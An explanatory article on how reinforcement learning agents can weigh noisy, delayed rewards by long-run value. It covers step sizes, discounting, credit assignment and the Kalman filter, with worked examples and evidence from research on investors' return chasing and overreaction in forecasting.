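# Training AI agents to act on long-run value rather than recent feedback

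## Reward, value and four ways recent feedback misleads an agent

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns to make decisions by acting and receiving numerical scores for the results. These scores are often noisy, and many arrive long after the decision that produced them. An agent that adjusts to the latest scores can drop a good choice after bad luck, or keep a bad one whose bad effects have not yet appeared. Training an agent to act on long-run value means designing its learning so that a short run of results changes its behaviour only as much as the evidence justifies.

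### The basic terms

A program buys pumps for a workshop. Each Monday it orders 100 pumps from one of several suppliers, and three months later a technician counts how many still run. The program is the agent, and its choice of supplier is the action. The count is the *reward*, the number an agent receives after a step, which here comes late. The *state* is whatever the agent can observe when it orders, such as stock levels, prices and past counts. The *policy* is the rule that turns a state into a choice, or into a probability for each possible choice.

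Many decisions have consequences spread over a long stretch of time, so one reward is not enough to judge them by. The *return* is the sum of the agent's rewards from some step on. Most methods shrink later rewards in that sum with a *discount factor*, γ, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward's weight once for each further step of delay:

return = r₀ + γ·r₁ + γ²·r₂ + γ³·r₃ + …

Here r₀ is the reward for the present step and r₁ is the reward one step later. *Value* is the expected return, meaning the return averaged over chance outcomes. Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues (2023) define two versions in *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. The value of a state is the expected return when the agent starts there and follows its policy. The value of an action is the expected return when the agent takes that action first and then follows its policy.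 Both depend on the policy. For example, cheap pumps are worth more to a buyer that keeps spares.

An agent receives rewards directly from the environment but has to estimate values from many rewards, and it is easy to mistake reward for value. Bista's textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) puts this mistake first in a list of practical pitfalls.

Results can vary because of noise or drift. *Noise* is variation that carries no information about future value, as when an unchanged supplier's batches score 83, 76 and 81. *Drift* is real change in what an action is worth, as when the supplier moves production to a worse factory. Piray and Daw (2021), in *A model for learning based on the joint estimation of stochasticity*, call the noise "stochasticity" and the drift "volatility". Their central point is that both make results harder to predict, but an agent should give each new result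 more weight as drift increases and less as noise increases.

### Two update rules

In the simplest version of the pump problem each order produces one late count and has no effect on later orders. A supplier's value is then just its average count, and the agent can keep a running estimate of it:

new estimate = old estimate + step size × (result − old estimate)

The part in brackets is the surprise. The *step size* (also called the learning rate, or the gain) is the share of the surprise that goes into the estimate. If the old estimate is 80 and a batch scores 60, the surprise is −20. A step size of 0.5 takes the estimate down to 70, and a step size of 0.1 takes it to 78. The estimate of 78 is more accurate if the batch was unlucky, and 70 is more accurate if the supplier has got worse, but we can't tell which from a single count.

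Substituting the rule into itself shows how much each past result counts. The latest result's weight is the step size, and each earlier result's weight is (1 − step size) times that of the result after it.

| Step size | Latest result | One before | Two before | Everything older, including the starting guess |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 50% | 25% | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| 0.1 | 10% | 9% | 8.1% | 72.9% |

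So the last three batches make up most of the estimate at 0.5 and a little over a quarter of it at 0.1.

An ordinary average, which weights all results equally, is the same rule with a step size that shrinks as 1/n, where n is the number of results so far. It suits a world that never changes. *Learning to Act*, a textbook chapter, gives the price of a grocery item as a case where it fails. The price fluctuates in the short term but rises slowly over the years, so newer prices are a better guide to today's. A constant step size can track that rise, but the estimate never settles because it shifts with each new fluctuation. The chapter adds that early results go out of date even when the outside world doesn't change, because the agent is improving and its later experience reflects what its actions are worth under a better policy.

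The running average has to wait for the final count. One-step temporal-difference learning does not. It keeps an estimate V for every state and updates as soon as the agent reaches the next one:

new V(s) = old V(s) + step size × [r + γ·V(s′) − old V(s)]

Here s is the state the agent has just left, s′ is the state it has entered, and r is the reward it received in between. The surprise is now the gap between the old estimate and one based on slightly more information. Suppose the agent expects 80 working pumps when it places an order. On delivery, the technician finds cracked casings, and past batches in that condition have averaged 50 working pumps. No reward has come in yet, so with a step size of 0.1 and no discounting, the agent lowers its estimate for the order to 80 + 0.1 × (0 + 50 − 80) = 77, three months before the working pumps are counted.

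This faster update can be less accurate because its target contains another estimate. If the 50 is based on two unlucky batches, the update carries the error in that estimate into the estimated value of the order.

### Four errors

"Recency bias" and "short-termism" loosely refer to at least four different errors: giving too much weight to the latest results, extrapolating a trend, using too short a horizon, and crediting the wrong action. These errors affect different parts of the agent's calculations, and fixing one can leave the others unchanged.

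An agent puts too much weight on the latest results when its step size is too large for the noise. For example, suppose two suppliers have true averages of 80 and 75 that never change, and the agent sees one new count from each supplier every week. The counts scatter around those averages with a standard deviation of 10. The variance of a running-average estimate settles at step size ÷ (2 − step size) times the variance of the noise. If the scatter follows a bell curve, noise alone will make the agent rank the worse supplier first in about 27% of weeks with a step size of 0.5, and in about 6% with a step size of 0.1.

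People make a version of this mistake. *Humans adapt rationally to approximate estimates of uncertainty* fitted learning rates to participants' choices in a task that varied drift and noise separately. Participants correctly learned faster when drift was high. They should also have learned more slowly when noise was high, but noise made no overall difference to their learning rates, and when drift was low, more noise made them learn faster. This last effect was modest (p = 0.031), but it is what we would expect if participants mistook some of the noise for change.

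Extrapolation means forecasting that a recent rise or fall will continue, and it needs an extra term. Hommes (2025), in *Adaptive Heuristics in Macroeconomics*, writes a simple forecasting rule that keeps it apart from the weight on the latest result:

forecast = α × last result + (1 − α) × old forecast + β × (last result − the one before)

When β is zero, this is the running average again, and the new forecast always lies between the old forecast and the last result. A positive β can push it outside that range. Suppose the last two pump counts were 75 and 80 and the old forecast was 75. With α = 0.5 and β = 0, the new forecast is 77.5. With α = 0.95 and β = 0.9, it is 84.25, higher than either count. Lowering α alone does not fix this. With α = 0.1 and β still at 0.9, the forecast is 80, compared with 75.5 without the trend term.

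Those two pairs of settings come from work on laboratory markets, in which groups of people forecast a price that depended on their own average forecast. Higher forecasts lowered the price in some markets and raised it in others. Hommes describes a genetic algorithm that closely reproduced the participants' behaviour. The algorithm searches for forecasting rules by keeping and mutating those that have done best. It settled near α = 0.5 and β = 0 in markets where higher forecasts lowered the price, and near α = 0.95 and β = 0.9 where they raised it.

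Trend-following was not simply a mistake in the second sort of market. It predicted the next price well because everyone else's forecasts kept the trend going, even while prices overshot the level that the fundamentals supported. Share markets resemble those markets more than the pump workshop does, because optimism raises share prices but a buyer's expectations don't make a pump last longer.

The basic running average has no trend term, but a neural network that takes a list of recent results as input can learn one. ("Momentum" in neural-network optimisers is a different thing: it carries part of earlier parameter adjustments over into the next one, and involves no forecast that rewards will keep rising.)

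Too short a horizon is an error of a different type, since it needs no noise at all. Imagine an action that pays +1 now and costs 3 ten steps later, and nothing else. Its total is −2, so an agent that cares about the whole sequence should refuse it. With discounting, its value is 1 − 3γ¹⁰:

| Discount factor | Weight on the later cost | Value of the action |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.8 | 0.107 | +0.68 |
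| 0.9 | 0.349 | −0.05 |
| 0.99 | 0.904 | −1.71 |
| 1 | 1 | −2 |

The action looks good at a discount factor of 0.8 and slightly bad at 0.9, with the sign changing at about 0.896. An agent trained at 0.8 could see this action's consequences a million times, estimate its value perfectly, and still take it. Neither a smaller step size nor more data would help, because the estimate is already accurate for a discount factor that gives later consequences too little weight. A hard cut-off causes the same error, since an agent that counts only the next nine steps values the action at +1 whatever its discount factor. A longer horizon includes later consequences but also lets more noise into each return, so the choice of horizon is a trade-off too.

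The remaining error is crediting a result to the wrong action. Suppose the agent buys from supplier A until the end of February and from supplier B after that, with both estimates at 80. A's winter pumps were poor, and their counts of 60 arrive through March, while the agent is ordering from B. If the program uses each incoming count to update the current supplier's estimate, four such counts at a step size of 0.1 lower B's estimate to about 73 before any of B's pumps have been tested. A's estimate is still 80, so the agent goes back to A. Smaller updates would only have delayed this, because B's estimate would still have moved toward A's results.

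In the workshop, a batch number on each pump fixes the problem, but most tasks have no equivalent. Pignatelli and colleagues trace the general question to Marvin Minsky, who asked in 1961 how to distribute credit for a success among the many decisions behind it. They illustrate it with a small decision tree. The agent picks one of two actions at every step and gets a reward of 1 or 0 at the end, which depends only on the first action. An agent that credits its most recent action will learn to prefer one later action over another, even though neither affects the reward. They write that when feedback is noisy, late and uninformative about causes, lucky outcomes are hard to tell from the results of good decisions.

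### The opposite error

All four errors can make an agent too responsive to recent feedback. The obvious fix, slowing down all of the agent's updates, causes underreaction, which means adjusting too little when the world really has changed.

If a supplier's true average falls permanently from 80 to 60 while a rival's stays at 65, an agent with a step size of 0.5 ranks the rival first after three new results, ignoring noise. With a step size of 0.1, it needs fourteen results, which adds fourteen weeks to the three months that each count takes to arrive. An agent that had kept an ordinary average over 100 earlier batches would need more than 300 new results. The best step size therefore depends on how fast the true averages drift as well as on how noisy the results are.

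Underreaction can come from the rule that turns estimates into choices, as well as from slow estimates. *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (Wang, Ward and Zhang, 2026) tested three language models (GPT-4.1, Gemini-2.5 and DeepSeek) on a two-armed bandit, a game in which the player repeatedly picks one of two options with unknown chances of paying out. Each model played 200 games of 100 rounds in every condition. When both options paid out 25% of the time, the models at the least random sampling setting gave at least 80% of their choices to a single option in 90 to 97% of games. Human players in earlier work had split their choices about evenly with the same odds.

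Wang and colleagues then fitted the running-average rule to those choices, along with a parameter for how strictly the player picks the option with the higher estimate. Typical step sizes were between 0.09 and 0.33, and the strictness parameter was at the top of its allowed range in nearly every condition. A small early lead in one option's estimate, often from luck alone, was enough to make the player choose that option for the rest of the game.

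This rigidity reduced the models' rewards very little in the experiment. When the two options were equally good, it made no difference which one a player stuck to. When one option gave a reward 75% of the time and the other 25%, each model at its best setting collected about 73 or 74 rewards, against an expected 75 for perfect play. But the odds never changed during a game, so the experiment did not test how the models would perform if they did.

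*CogJev* (2026) includes a bandit task in which the better option reverses. Some of the decision models it tested adapted well. Intern, for example, chose the new best option 42.0% of the time in the first five rounds after a reversal and 91.3% of the time in rounds 15 to 19. Four others still chose it 42.7% to 55.0% of the time in those later rounds, roughly chance. Minitaur picked the same option in all 800 rounds because its output probability for that option, which varied between 0.56 and 0.93, never fell below one half.

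## How investors chase recent returns, and why

Investors tend to make the opposite mistake from the language models that stuck with one option for a whole game. After shares have risen, many investors expect them to keep rising and put more money in. Their behaviour is a useful test case for building agents that learn from noisy rewards, because researchers can compare decades of recorded expectations with later share prices.

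### Expectations follow the past year

*Expectations of Returns and Expected Returns* (Greenwood and Shleifer, 2014) combined six American sources covering 1963 to 2011. Four surveyed individual investors or consumers, one surveyed chief financial officers, and one tracked the outlook in more than 120 investment newsletters. These groups differed in expertise and answered different questions, but their optimism rose and fell together. The average correlation between pairs of sources was 0.43, and the correlation between Gallup's investors and the financial officers was 0.77.

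Most investors became more optimistic after the market had done well. In the Gallup survey, the market's return over the previous twelve months accounted for 61% of the variation in optimism. A 20% rise in prices over the year raised the return that people expected for the next year by about 1.8 percentage points. Expected returns peaked at 14.3% in January 2000, shortly before the dot-com crash, and were lowest in February 2009, at 3.9%, a month before American share prices began a long recovery.

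The link was weaker in the other sources. The past year's investment returns explained 13% to 19% of the variation in four of them, and almost none in the economist Robert Shiller's survey of individual investors. Optimism in that survey followed the level of share prices relative to dividends.

If these expectations had been accurate, later returns would have risen one for one with them. Instead, the relationship was negative in all six sources, though it was statistically significant only for the newsletters and for a University of Michigan survey with 22 data points. *The Return of Survey Expectations* (Shleifer, 2019) similarly reports that investors in the Gallup survey expected too much after good years, and that returns the following year were, if anything, low. There is therefore strong evidence that people expect too much after a good year, but it only weakly supports the claim that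 their optimism predicts a bad year.

People also act on these beliefs to some extent. Gallup's measure of optimism had a correlation of 0.69 with the flow of money into share funds. But *Investor Beliefs and Expectation Formation* (Giglio, Maggiori and colleagues, 2025), a review of survey research, describes the effect of changing beliefs on financial decisions as systematic but muted.

### How far back investors look

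To find out which past results mattered, Greenwood and Shleifer regressed expectations on a weighted sum of past quarterly investment returns:

expectation = a + b × (w₀R₀ + w₁R₁ + w₂R₂ + …), where wⱼ is proportional to λʲ

R₀ is the latest quarter's investment return, R₁ is the one before, and λ is the weight of each quarter relative to the quarter after it. This weighted sum is the running average from the pump example, with a step size of 1 − λ. Estimates of λ ranged from 0.33 to 0.92 across the sources and averaged 0.56, which gives a step size of 0.44 per quarter. At that rate, a return from a year ago counts a tenth as much as the latest one. Flows into share funds gave a λ of 0.65, so older returns had slightly more influence on what investors did than on their survey answers.

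In that regression, the weights must shrink by the same proportion each quarter. Da, Huang and Jin (2020), in *Extrapolative beliefs in the cross-section*, dropped this restriction and estimated a separate weight for each past week's return. Their data came from Forcerank, a website that ran contests in which users ranked ten shares by how well they expected each to do over the next week. The sample had 1,045 users, 293 shares and 1,396 contests from 2016 and 2017. A user's top choice scored ten and the bottom choice scored one. They regressed each share's average score on its returns in each of the previous twelve weeks, measured relative to the other shares in the contest.

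A share ranked about 1.7 places higher if it had beaten its rivals by 10 percentage points in the latest week, but only about half a place higher if it had done so the week before. The table compares these separate estimates with the constant decay rate of 0.549 per week that Da, Huang and Jin (2018) fitted in an earlier draft.

| Week of the investment return | Coefficient | Weight relative to latest week | Same weight under constant decay |
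| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Latest | 16.98 | 100% | 100% |
| 1 week earlier | 5.14 | 30% | 55% |
| 2 weeks earlier | 4.33 | 25% | 30% |
| 3 weeks earlier | 2.82 | 17% | 17% |
| 4 weeks earlier | 3.70 | 22% | 9% |
| 5 to 7 weeks earlier (average) | 2.37 | 14% | 3% |
| 8 to 11 weeks earlier (average) | 1.58 | 9% | under 1% |

The latest week has the most influence, but older weeks keep more influence than they would if it decayed at a constant rate. A running average with a single step size can't produce this pattern, so anyone who wants to know how an agent weights its history should estimate the effect of each lag separately before fitting a single decay rate.

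Financial professionals gave older returns more relative weight than other users did. In the draft, each additional week multiplied a return's weight by 0.773 for professionals and 0.552 for everyone else, so a return from four weeks earlier had 36% of the latest week's influence among professionals and 9% among the others. However, only 72 users said they were professionals, and past investment returns explained just 6% of the variation in scores in the full sample, so users were also relying on much else.

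Shares with higher Forcerank scores did worse the following week. A strategy of buying low-ranked shares and selling high-ranked ones earned about 0.07% a day, or 18% a year, after adjustment for standard risk factors and known price patterns. Da and colleagues found strong extrapolation both before and after Forcerank stopped paying cash prizes in June 2016, which suggests that lack of effort doesn't explain it. They also found a similar pattern of lags in the first-time purchases of frequent traders at a discount broker in the 1990s, who were risking their own money.

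### Some forecasters do the opposite

Thesmar and Verner (2026), in *Beliefs and Stock Market Fluctuations*, reconstructed the investment returns that Value Line, an independent share-analysis firm, expected in each year from 1956 to 2024. Value Line became less optimistic after the market had risen, and its forecasts predicted later returns. The table uses figures from the paper's appendix to show how much the forecasts of Value Line and several other groups changed when the market's return over the previous year was 10 percentage points higher, after allowing for company earnings.

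| Forecaster | Change in forecast (percentage points) | Statistically significant? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share analysts | −1.4 | Yes |
| Value Line | −1.2 | Yes |
| Institutional investors (Shiller) | −0.8 | Yes |
| Economic forecasters (Livingston survey) | −0.1 | No |
| Individual investors (Shiller) | 0.0 | No |
| Chief financial officers | +0.4 | Yes |
| Individual investors (several surveys combined) | +0.5 | Yes |

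Value Line looked about four years ahead and most of the others one year, so the sizes of the responses are not strictly comparable. The signs are more informative, and they don't consistently separate professionals from amateurs. Financial officers extrapolated, and one of the two series for individual investors shows no response.

The same appendix suggests how forecasters should have responded to recent returns. For each 10 points the market gained in one year, its investment return over the next four years was 0.4 points lower, a difference too small to distinguish from zero. A forecaster could therefore have ignored the past year's gain with almost no loss of accuracy. Value Line had its own bias. When shares were cheap relative to their long-run earnings, it raised its forecasts about twice as much as later investment returns justified.

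Thesmar and Verner use a small model to show how both types of investor affect prices. Sophisticated investors forecast correctly, while naive investors add μ times the latest investment return, R, to the correct forecast. Let α be the naive investors' share of the market, and let k be the average expected investment return at which people are willing to hold all the shares. Prices then settle where:

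naive forecast = k + (1 − α)·μ·R

correct forecast = k − α·μ·R

Suppose half the market in this model is naive, μ is 0.1 and shares have just gained 20%. Naive investors expect one percentage point more than k, but the correct forecast is one point less than k, because their own buying has pushed prices up and so reduced later returns.

### What bad timing costs

Estimates of the cost to fund investors compare two investment returns. The fund's own return is what a person earns by buying at the start and holding. The money-weighted return is the constant rate at which investors' actual deposits and withdrawals would have grown to their final balance, and it gives more weight to periods when investors had more money in the fund. Morningstar, an investment research firm, publishes this comparison every year in *Mind the Gap*. The 2025 edition put the money-weighted return for American funds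 at about 7.0% a year over the ten years to the end of 2024, 1.2 percentage points below the funds' own return of 8.2%.

This method can show a gap even when investors make no bad decisions. If a saver puts $1,000 into a fund at the start of each of two years, and the fund gains 20% in the first year and nothing in the second, the fund's average return is 9.5% a year. The saver ends up with $2,200, a money-weighted return of 6.5% a year. The three-point gap looks like bad timing, but the saver just deposited the same amount each year. If the flat year had come first, the saver's money-weighted return would have been 12.8% a year, which would have looked like skilled timing.

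The 1.2 points therefore reflect both return chasing and when people happened to have money to invest. Comparing investors with someone who makes regular, planned deposits into the same funds would separate the two effects better.

### When following a trend works

Following a trend is sometimes profitable. *Returns to Buying Winners and Selling Losers* (Jegadeesh and Titman, 1993) tested a strategy of buying the American shares with the highest returns over the past three to twelve months and selling those with the lowest. Between 1965 and 1989, ranking shares on six months of returns and holding them for the next six earned about 12% a year. Economists call this pattern momentum. In 2001, Jegadeesh and Titman found that it had continued through the 1990s, so the original result was probably not a fluke.

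But in the 1993 study, part of momentum's first-year gain disappeared over the following two years. The strategy can also fail abruptly. *Momentum Crashes* (Daniel and Moskowitz, 2016) reports that between March and May 2009 the worst past performers rose 163% while the best rose 8%. Anyone who had bought the winners and sold the losers short took a large loss. The strategy also requires a lot of trading, which costs money.

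These results are compatible with the evidence on extrapolation because the two concern different horizons. On Forcerank, the shares that users favoured after a good week did worse the following week. Over three to twelve months, shares that outperformed have tended to keep doing so, though part of that gain has reversed over several years. Momentum also compares shares with each other, while the surveys mostly asked about the whole market. A recent rise can therefore point to higher returns, lower returns or neither, depending on what the forecaster is trying to predict.

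Momentum can arise even when no one misjudges a trend. *Beliefs Aggregation and Return Predictability* (Kyle, Obizhaeva and Wang, 2023) models traders who apply the rules of probability consistently but disagree about how precise their private information is. These traders also speculate on how the disagreement will develop, which dampens price movements and produces momentum. The result is theoretical, but it shows that a predictable trend is weak evidence that the people trading on it are irrational. For a learning agent, the practical question is whether the extra reward a trend predicts over the agent's horizon exceeds what it loses by switching.

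### Measuring overreaction in the laboratory

Market data are poor at showing why people chase. Nobody knows the true process behind share prices, and researchers cannot see everything that an investor has read. What looks like overreaction could be a sensible response to information missing from the data. Experimenters avoid both problems by generating the numbers themselves, usually with this rule:

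next number = mean + ρ × (current number − mean) + random shock

The *persistence*, ρ, is the share of the current deviation from the mean that is expected to remain at the next step. Suppose the mean is 75 and the current number is 85. The best forecast is 81 if the persistence is 0.6, and 75 if it is zero, because then the current number doesn't help predict the next one.

A common test asks whether people's forecast errors are related to how they changed their minds:

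forecast error = a + b × forecast revision

The revision is the new forecast minus the old forecast of the same outcome, and the error is the outcome minus the new forecast. Suppose someone forecasts 75, hears good news and moves to 81, and the outcome is 78. The revision is +6 and the error is −3. If this is typical, b is −0.5, and the forecaster should have moved only half as far. A negative b means overreaction, and a positive b means underreaction. Someone who uses the available information well has a b of zero.

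In *Overreaction in Macroeconomic Expectations*, Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues (2020) applied this test to individual professionals' forecasts of 22 economic and financial series. The coefficients were mostly negative, and more negative for less persistent series.

*Overreaction and Working Memory* (Afrouzi, Kwon and colleagues, 2020) describes the test's weaknesses in detail. A random slip that makes a forecast too high also makes the revision too high and the error too low, so such slips alone can produce a negative b. If persistence is close to zero, a good forecaster hardly revises, which leaves little data for estimating b. When experimenters control the process, they can use a more direct measure, which compares how strongly forecasts respond to the latest number with the true persistence.

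Afrouzi and colleagues recruited 207 people online and gave each of them a series with a persistence of 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 or 1. Participants saw 40 past numbers and then made forecasts for 40 rounds, earning more for greater accuracy. When the true persistence was 1, forecasts responded to the latest number about as strongly as they should. When it was 0, forecasts should not have responded to the latest number, but they moved by roughly 0.45 for each point of change in it.

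Participants adapted to the series they saw, but not enough. An ordinary regression on the same numbers came close to the right answer, so lack of data doesn't explain why they adapted too little. In another experiment, with MIT students, telling half of them the general form of the process made no visible difference.

The published version, *Overreaction in Expectations* (Afrouzi, Kwon and colleagues, 2023), confirms that overreaction is greatest for the least persistent series, and adds that it grows with the forecast horizon. This is awkward for anyone training agents, because the latest result deserves the least attention when persistence is low.

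### Three explanations for overreaction

The participants in those experiments had to work out the persistence themselves. In *Overreaction in Expectations under Signal Extraction* (2025, revised July 2026), Duffy, Hanaki and Yoo instead gave 124 students in Osaka the exact formula and all its parameters. The students had to answer questions about the formula correctly before starting, and it stayed on screen throughout. The mean was always 75, and the persistence was either 0 or 0.6. In each of 40 rounds, students forecast the current number, which they could not yet see, and the next one. Half also received a private signal each round, equal to the current number plus random noise.

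Duffy and colleagues used this design to compare three explanations. The simplest is that people overestimate persistence, meaning they expect an unusual number to take longer to return to normal than it will.

Another is overconfidence in signals. In this experiment the signal's noise was as large as the random shocks to the number itself, so a student should have moved halfway from the prior forecast towards the signal. Someone who thinks the signal is more precise than it is will move further.

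The remaining explanation, *diagnostic expectations*, is that people exaggerate whatever the news has made more likely:

forecast = correct forecast + θ × (correct forecast − previous correct forecast)

If news raises the correct forecast from 75 to 78 and θ is 0.5, the person forecasts 79.5. In Shleifer's example, companies whose earnings have grown very fast are more likely than others to become the next Google, but share analysts forecast as if many more of them will than actually do. From 1981 to 2015, the tenth of shares with the highest growth forecasts returned an average of 3% in the following year, compared with 15% for the tenth with the lowest.

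Each explanation predicts overreaction in different conditions. The table sets the predictions for b beside the results.

| | Signal, persistence 0 | Signal, persistence 0.6 | No signal, persistence 0 | No signal, persistence 0.6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Overestimated persistence | zero | negative | negative | negative |
| Overconfidence in signals | negative | negative | does not apply | does not apply |
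| Diagnostic expectations | zero | negative | no clear prediction | negative |
| Observed b | −0.31 | −0.32 | −0.68 | −0.38 |
| Persistence implied by forecasts | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.76 |

Students overreacted in all four conditions. Overconfidence in signals cannot fully explain this, because they also overreacted when they had no signals. Diagnostic expectations cannot explain overreaction when persistence is zero, because news about the current number is then irrelevant to the next one, so there is nothing to exaggerate.

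The bottom row is the best evidence that students overestimated persistence. It comes from comparing each student's forecasts of the current and next numbers. With no signal and a true persistence of zero, a student who put the current number at 81 would typically put the next one at nearly 79, when the right answer was 75. The forecasts implied a long-run mean between 74 and 75 in every condition, so the students knew where the numbers would return to but expected them to return too slowly.

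Overestimated persistence doesn't explain one result. It predicts a b of zero when students have a signal and persistence is zero, but the observed b was −0.31. Overconfidence does predict a negative b in that condition, and 18 of the 26 students who overreacted there put too much weight on their signals.

Duffy and colleagues attribute 80% of the overreaction cases in the two signal conditions to overestimated persistence, alone or together with overconfidence, and 13% to overconfidence alone. They count any estimate above the true figure as a bias, however small the difference. I think these shares are good evidence that overestimated persistence is common, but much weaker evidence of how much each bias contributes to overreaction.

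The experiments also don't settle why people overreact. If someone treats a persistence of 0.2 as 0.5, the excess response is 0.3 one step ahead but only 0.03 five steps ahead, because both the correct response and the mistaken one fade. Afrouzi and colleagues found more overreaction at longer horizons, which a wrong persistence alone would not produce for a series like this. They suggest that people start from the latest number when they estimate the long-run mean, and recall older numbers only as far as the effort seems worthwhile. This account fits Duffy and colleagues' students less well, because they knew the mean. In both accounts, people start from the latest number and adjust too little.

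Overestimating persistence distorts estimates of long-run value more than it distorts a single forecast. Suppose an agent's reward is one point above normal, and a fraction ρ of this advantage remains after each step. With a discount factor γ, the total value of the advantage is 1 ÷ (1 − γρ). At γ = 0.99 and a true persistence of 0.6, it is worth about 2.5 points. An agent that believed the persistence was 0.76, the same error made by the students without signals, would value it at about 4 points. If the true persistence was zero and the agent believed it was 0.64, it would value a lucky one-point gain at 2.7 points.

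### Why the average forecast can underreact

Studies of professional forecasters often find that individuals overreact while their average forecast underreacts. This can happen when each forecaster has different information.

In an example from the condition with private signals and a persistence of zero, everyone starts with a forecast of 75 and the current number is 81. Individual signals are scattered around 81, and each person sensibly moves halfway towards their own, because half of the variation in signals is noise. Across a large group the noise cancels out, so the average signal is very close to 81, but the average forecast moves only halfway there, to 78. It has risen by 3 and is still 3 too low, which gives a b of +1 for the average even though every individual has done the best they could.

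Now suppose that everyone is overconfident and moves 60% of the way. Individuals then respond too strongly to noisy signals, so their b over many rounds is −0.17. The average forecast in this round rises to 78.6, which is still 2.4 too low, so its b is +0.67. The same forecasts therefore show overreaction by individuals and underreaction by the group.

Duffy and colleagues observed this split. When forecasters had private signals, the median forecast underreacted, with b at +0.65 for a persistence of zero and +0.76 for 0.6. Without signals, everyone had the same information, so there was no private noise to cancel. The median then overreacted as individuals did, with b at −0.93 and −0.46 (the second only marginally significant).

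In *Imperfect Macroeconomic Expectations*, Angeletos, Huo and Sastry (2020) found that expectations respond too little at first to the main shocks behind booms and recessions, then overshoot later. Their explanation combines scattered, noisy information with too much extrapolation. People initially discount their private evidence because it is weak. As evidence builds up, they catch up with the change, and then they expect it to last longer than it does.

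The same could happen in a group of agents that each learn from their own samples. Their average estimate might adjust slowly even if every agent were overreacting to noise, so a test for overreaction has to examine the agents individually.

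## Setting how fast value estimates should move

The best step size is small enough to limit the effect of noise but large enough to keep up with changes in the true value. When the true value drifts at random, an exact formula gives the step size that makes the estimates most accurate. This step size depends only on how large the drift is relative to the noise.

### The best step size for a drifting value

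Suppose a supplier's true average follows a *random walk*, moving up or down a little at random between batches, and each count is the current average plus noise. Let s be the drift variance (the variance of each move) divided by the noise variance. The best step size depends only on this ratio, so we can set the noise variance to 1, as *Uncertainty-driven regulation of learning and exploration in adolescents* does when it fits the same model to people's choices.

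Let E be the variance of the estimate's error just after a result comes in. Before the next result the true value moves, which raises the error variance to E + s. The agent then has two independent guides to the current value: its old estimate, with variance E + s, and the new result, with variance 1. The most accurate average weights each in inverse proportion to its variance, so the new result gets a weight of

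a = (E + s) ÷ (E + s + 1)

This weight is the step size. The averaged estimate has an error variance of (E + s) × 1 ÷ (E + s + 1), which is the same number, so the new E equals a. After many results E stops changing, and we can put a in place of E:

a = (a + s) ÷ (a + s + 1), which simplifies to a² + s·a − s = 0

The positive solution is

a = (−s + √(s² + 4s)) ÷ 2

This is the steady state of the Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking a changing quantity from noisy measurements. *Step-size Optimization for Continual Learning* (Degris, Javed et al., 2024) credits the formula to a 1981 paper by Richard Sutton.

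If s is 0.01, the best step size is 0.095, and so is the mean squared error. For any other fixed step size, the error is the sum of a part from noise, a ÷ (2 − a), and a part from drift, s(1 − a)² ÷ (a(2 − a)):

| Step size | Error from noise | Error from drift | Mean squared error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.493 | 0.50 |
| 0.05 | 0.026 | 0.093 | 0.12 |
| 0.095 | 0.050 | 0.045 | 0.095 |
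| 0.2 | 0.111 | 0.018 | 0.13 |
| 0.5 | 0.333 | 0.003 | 0.34 |

At a step size of 0.5, the mean squared error is about 3.5 times the minimum, nearly all of it from noise. At 0.01, it is about 5 times the minimum because the estimate is usually far behind the true value. The noise in the pump counts had a standard deviation of 10, so an s of 0.01 would mean that a supplier's average typically moves by one pump between batches. The typical error would then be about 3 pumps at the best step size, 6 at 0.5 and 7 at 0.01.

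Smaller mistakes do much less harm. The best step size is close to √s when s is small, so overestimating the drift variance fourfold roughly doubles the step size. At s = 0.01, this raises the mean squared error by 26%, as does underestimating the drift variance fourfold. Rough estimates of the noise and the drift are enough to avoid most of the added error.

Conversely, a step size of a is best when s = a² ÷ (1 − a), so 0.5 is best when the drift variance is half the noise variance. In the workshop, that would be the case if a supplier's true average typically moved by 7 pumps between batches.

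A new agent should start with larger steps, since its first estimate is only a guess. The full Kalman filter, on which Piray and Daw build their model of learning, does this automatically. If the agent knows nothing at first and s is 0.01, its first four step sizes are 1, 0.50, 0.34 and 0.26. These are almost the same as the early step sizes of an ordinary average, but later ones level off at 0.095 instead of shrinking towards zero.

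### What a large step size does to choices

Suppose two options pay 1.0 and 0.8 on average, and these averages never change. The noise has a standard deviation of 1, and the agent sees a result from both options in every round and picks the one with the higher estimate. Once the estimates have settled into their long-run pattern, bell-curve noise gives these figures:

| Step size | Ordinary average with the same noise | Rounds with the wrong choice | Rounds in which the choice changes |
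| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 3 results | 40% | 32% |
| 0.1 | 19 results | 27% | 12% |
| 0.02 | 99 results | 8% | 2% |

At a step size of 0.5, the agent does little better than choosing at random, and it switches options in about a third of rounds even though neither option ever changes. Each wrong choice reduces reward by 0.2 on average, so the agent loses 0.08 per round, compared with 0.016 at a step size of 0.02. Any penalty for switching would widen the gap.

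Even here, small steps make the agent slower to correct wrong starting estimates. Suppose the worse option's starting estimate is one point above the better option's. Ignoring noise, an agent with a step size of 0.5 corrects the ranking in 3 rounds, while one with a step size of 0.02 needs 89. Starting with large steps and shrinking them avoids most of this delay.

The example also understates the risk of learning fast, because most agents see only the result of the option they pick. If bad luck makes such an agent stop picking the better option, it gets no new results to correct its low estimate, and the mistake can last much longer.

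### A guarantee for any path

True values don't have to follow a random walk. Khodadadian (2026), in *Stochastic Tracking of Drifting Affine Fixed Points*, proves an upper limit on the error for any path. For a running average it is

total squared error ≤ D²/a + a·τ·σ²·T/(2 − a) + W/a²

The total covers T rounds, and σ² is the noise variance. The three parts have different causes:

- D²/a comes from the starting estimate, which is wrong by D.
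- a·τ·σ²·T/(2 − a) comes from noise. The factor τ is 1 when the noise in each result is independent of the rest, and larger when noise comes in streaks.
- W/a² comes from lagging behind the true value. W is the sum of the squared moves that the true value makes.

A larger step size reduces the errors from the starting estimate and from lag, and increases the error from noise. If the starting estimate is exact, the step size that minimises a slightly simplified version of the limit is

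a = (2W ÷ (τ·σ²·T))^(1/3)

This tuned step size grows with the movement of the true value and shrinks with the noise, like the Kalman one.

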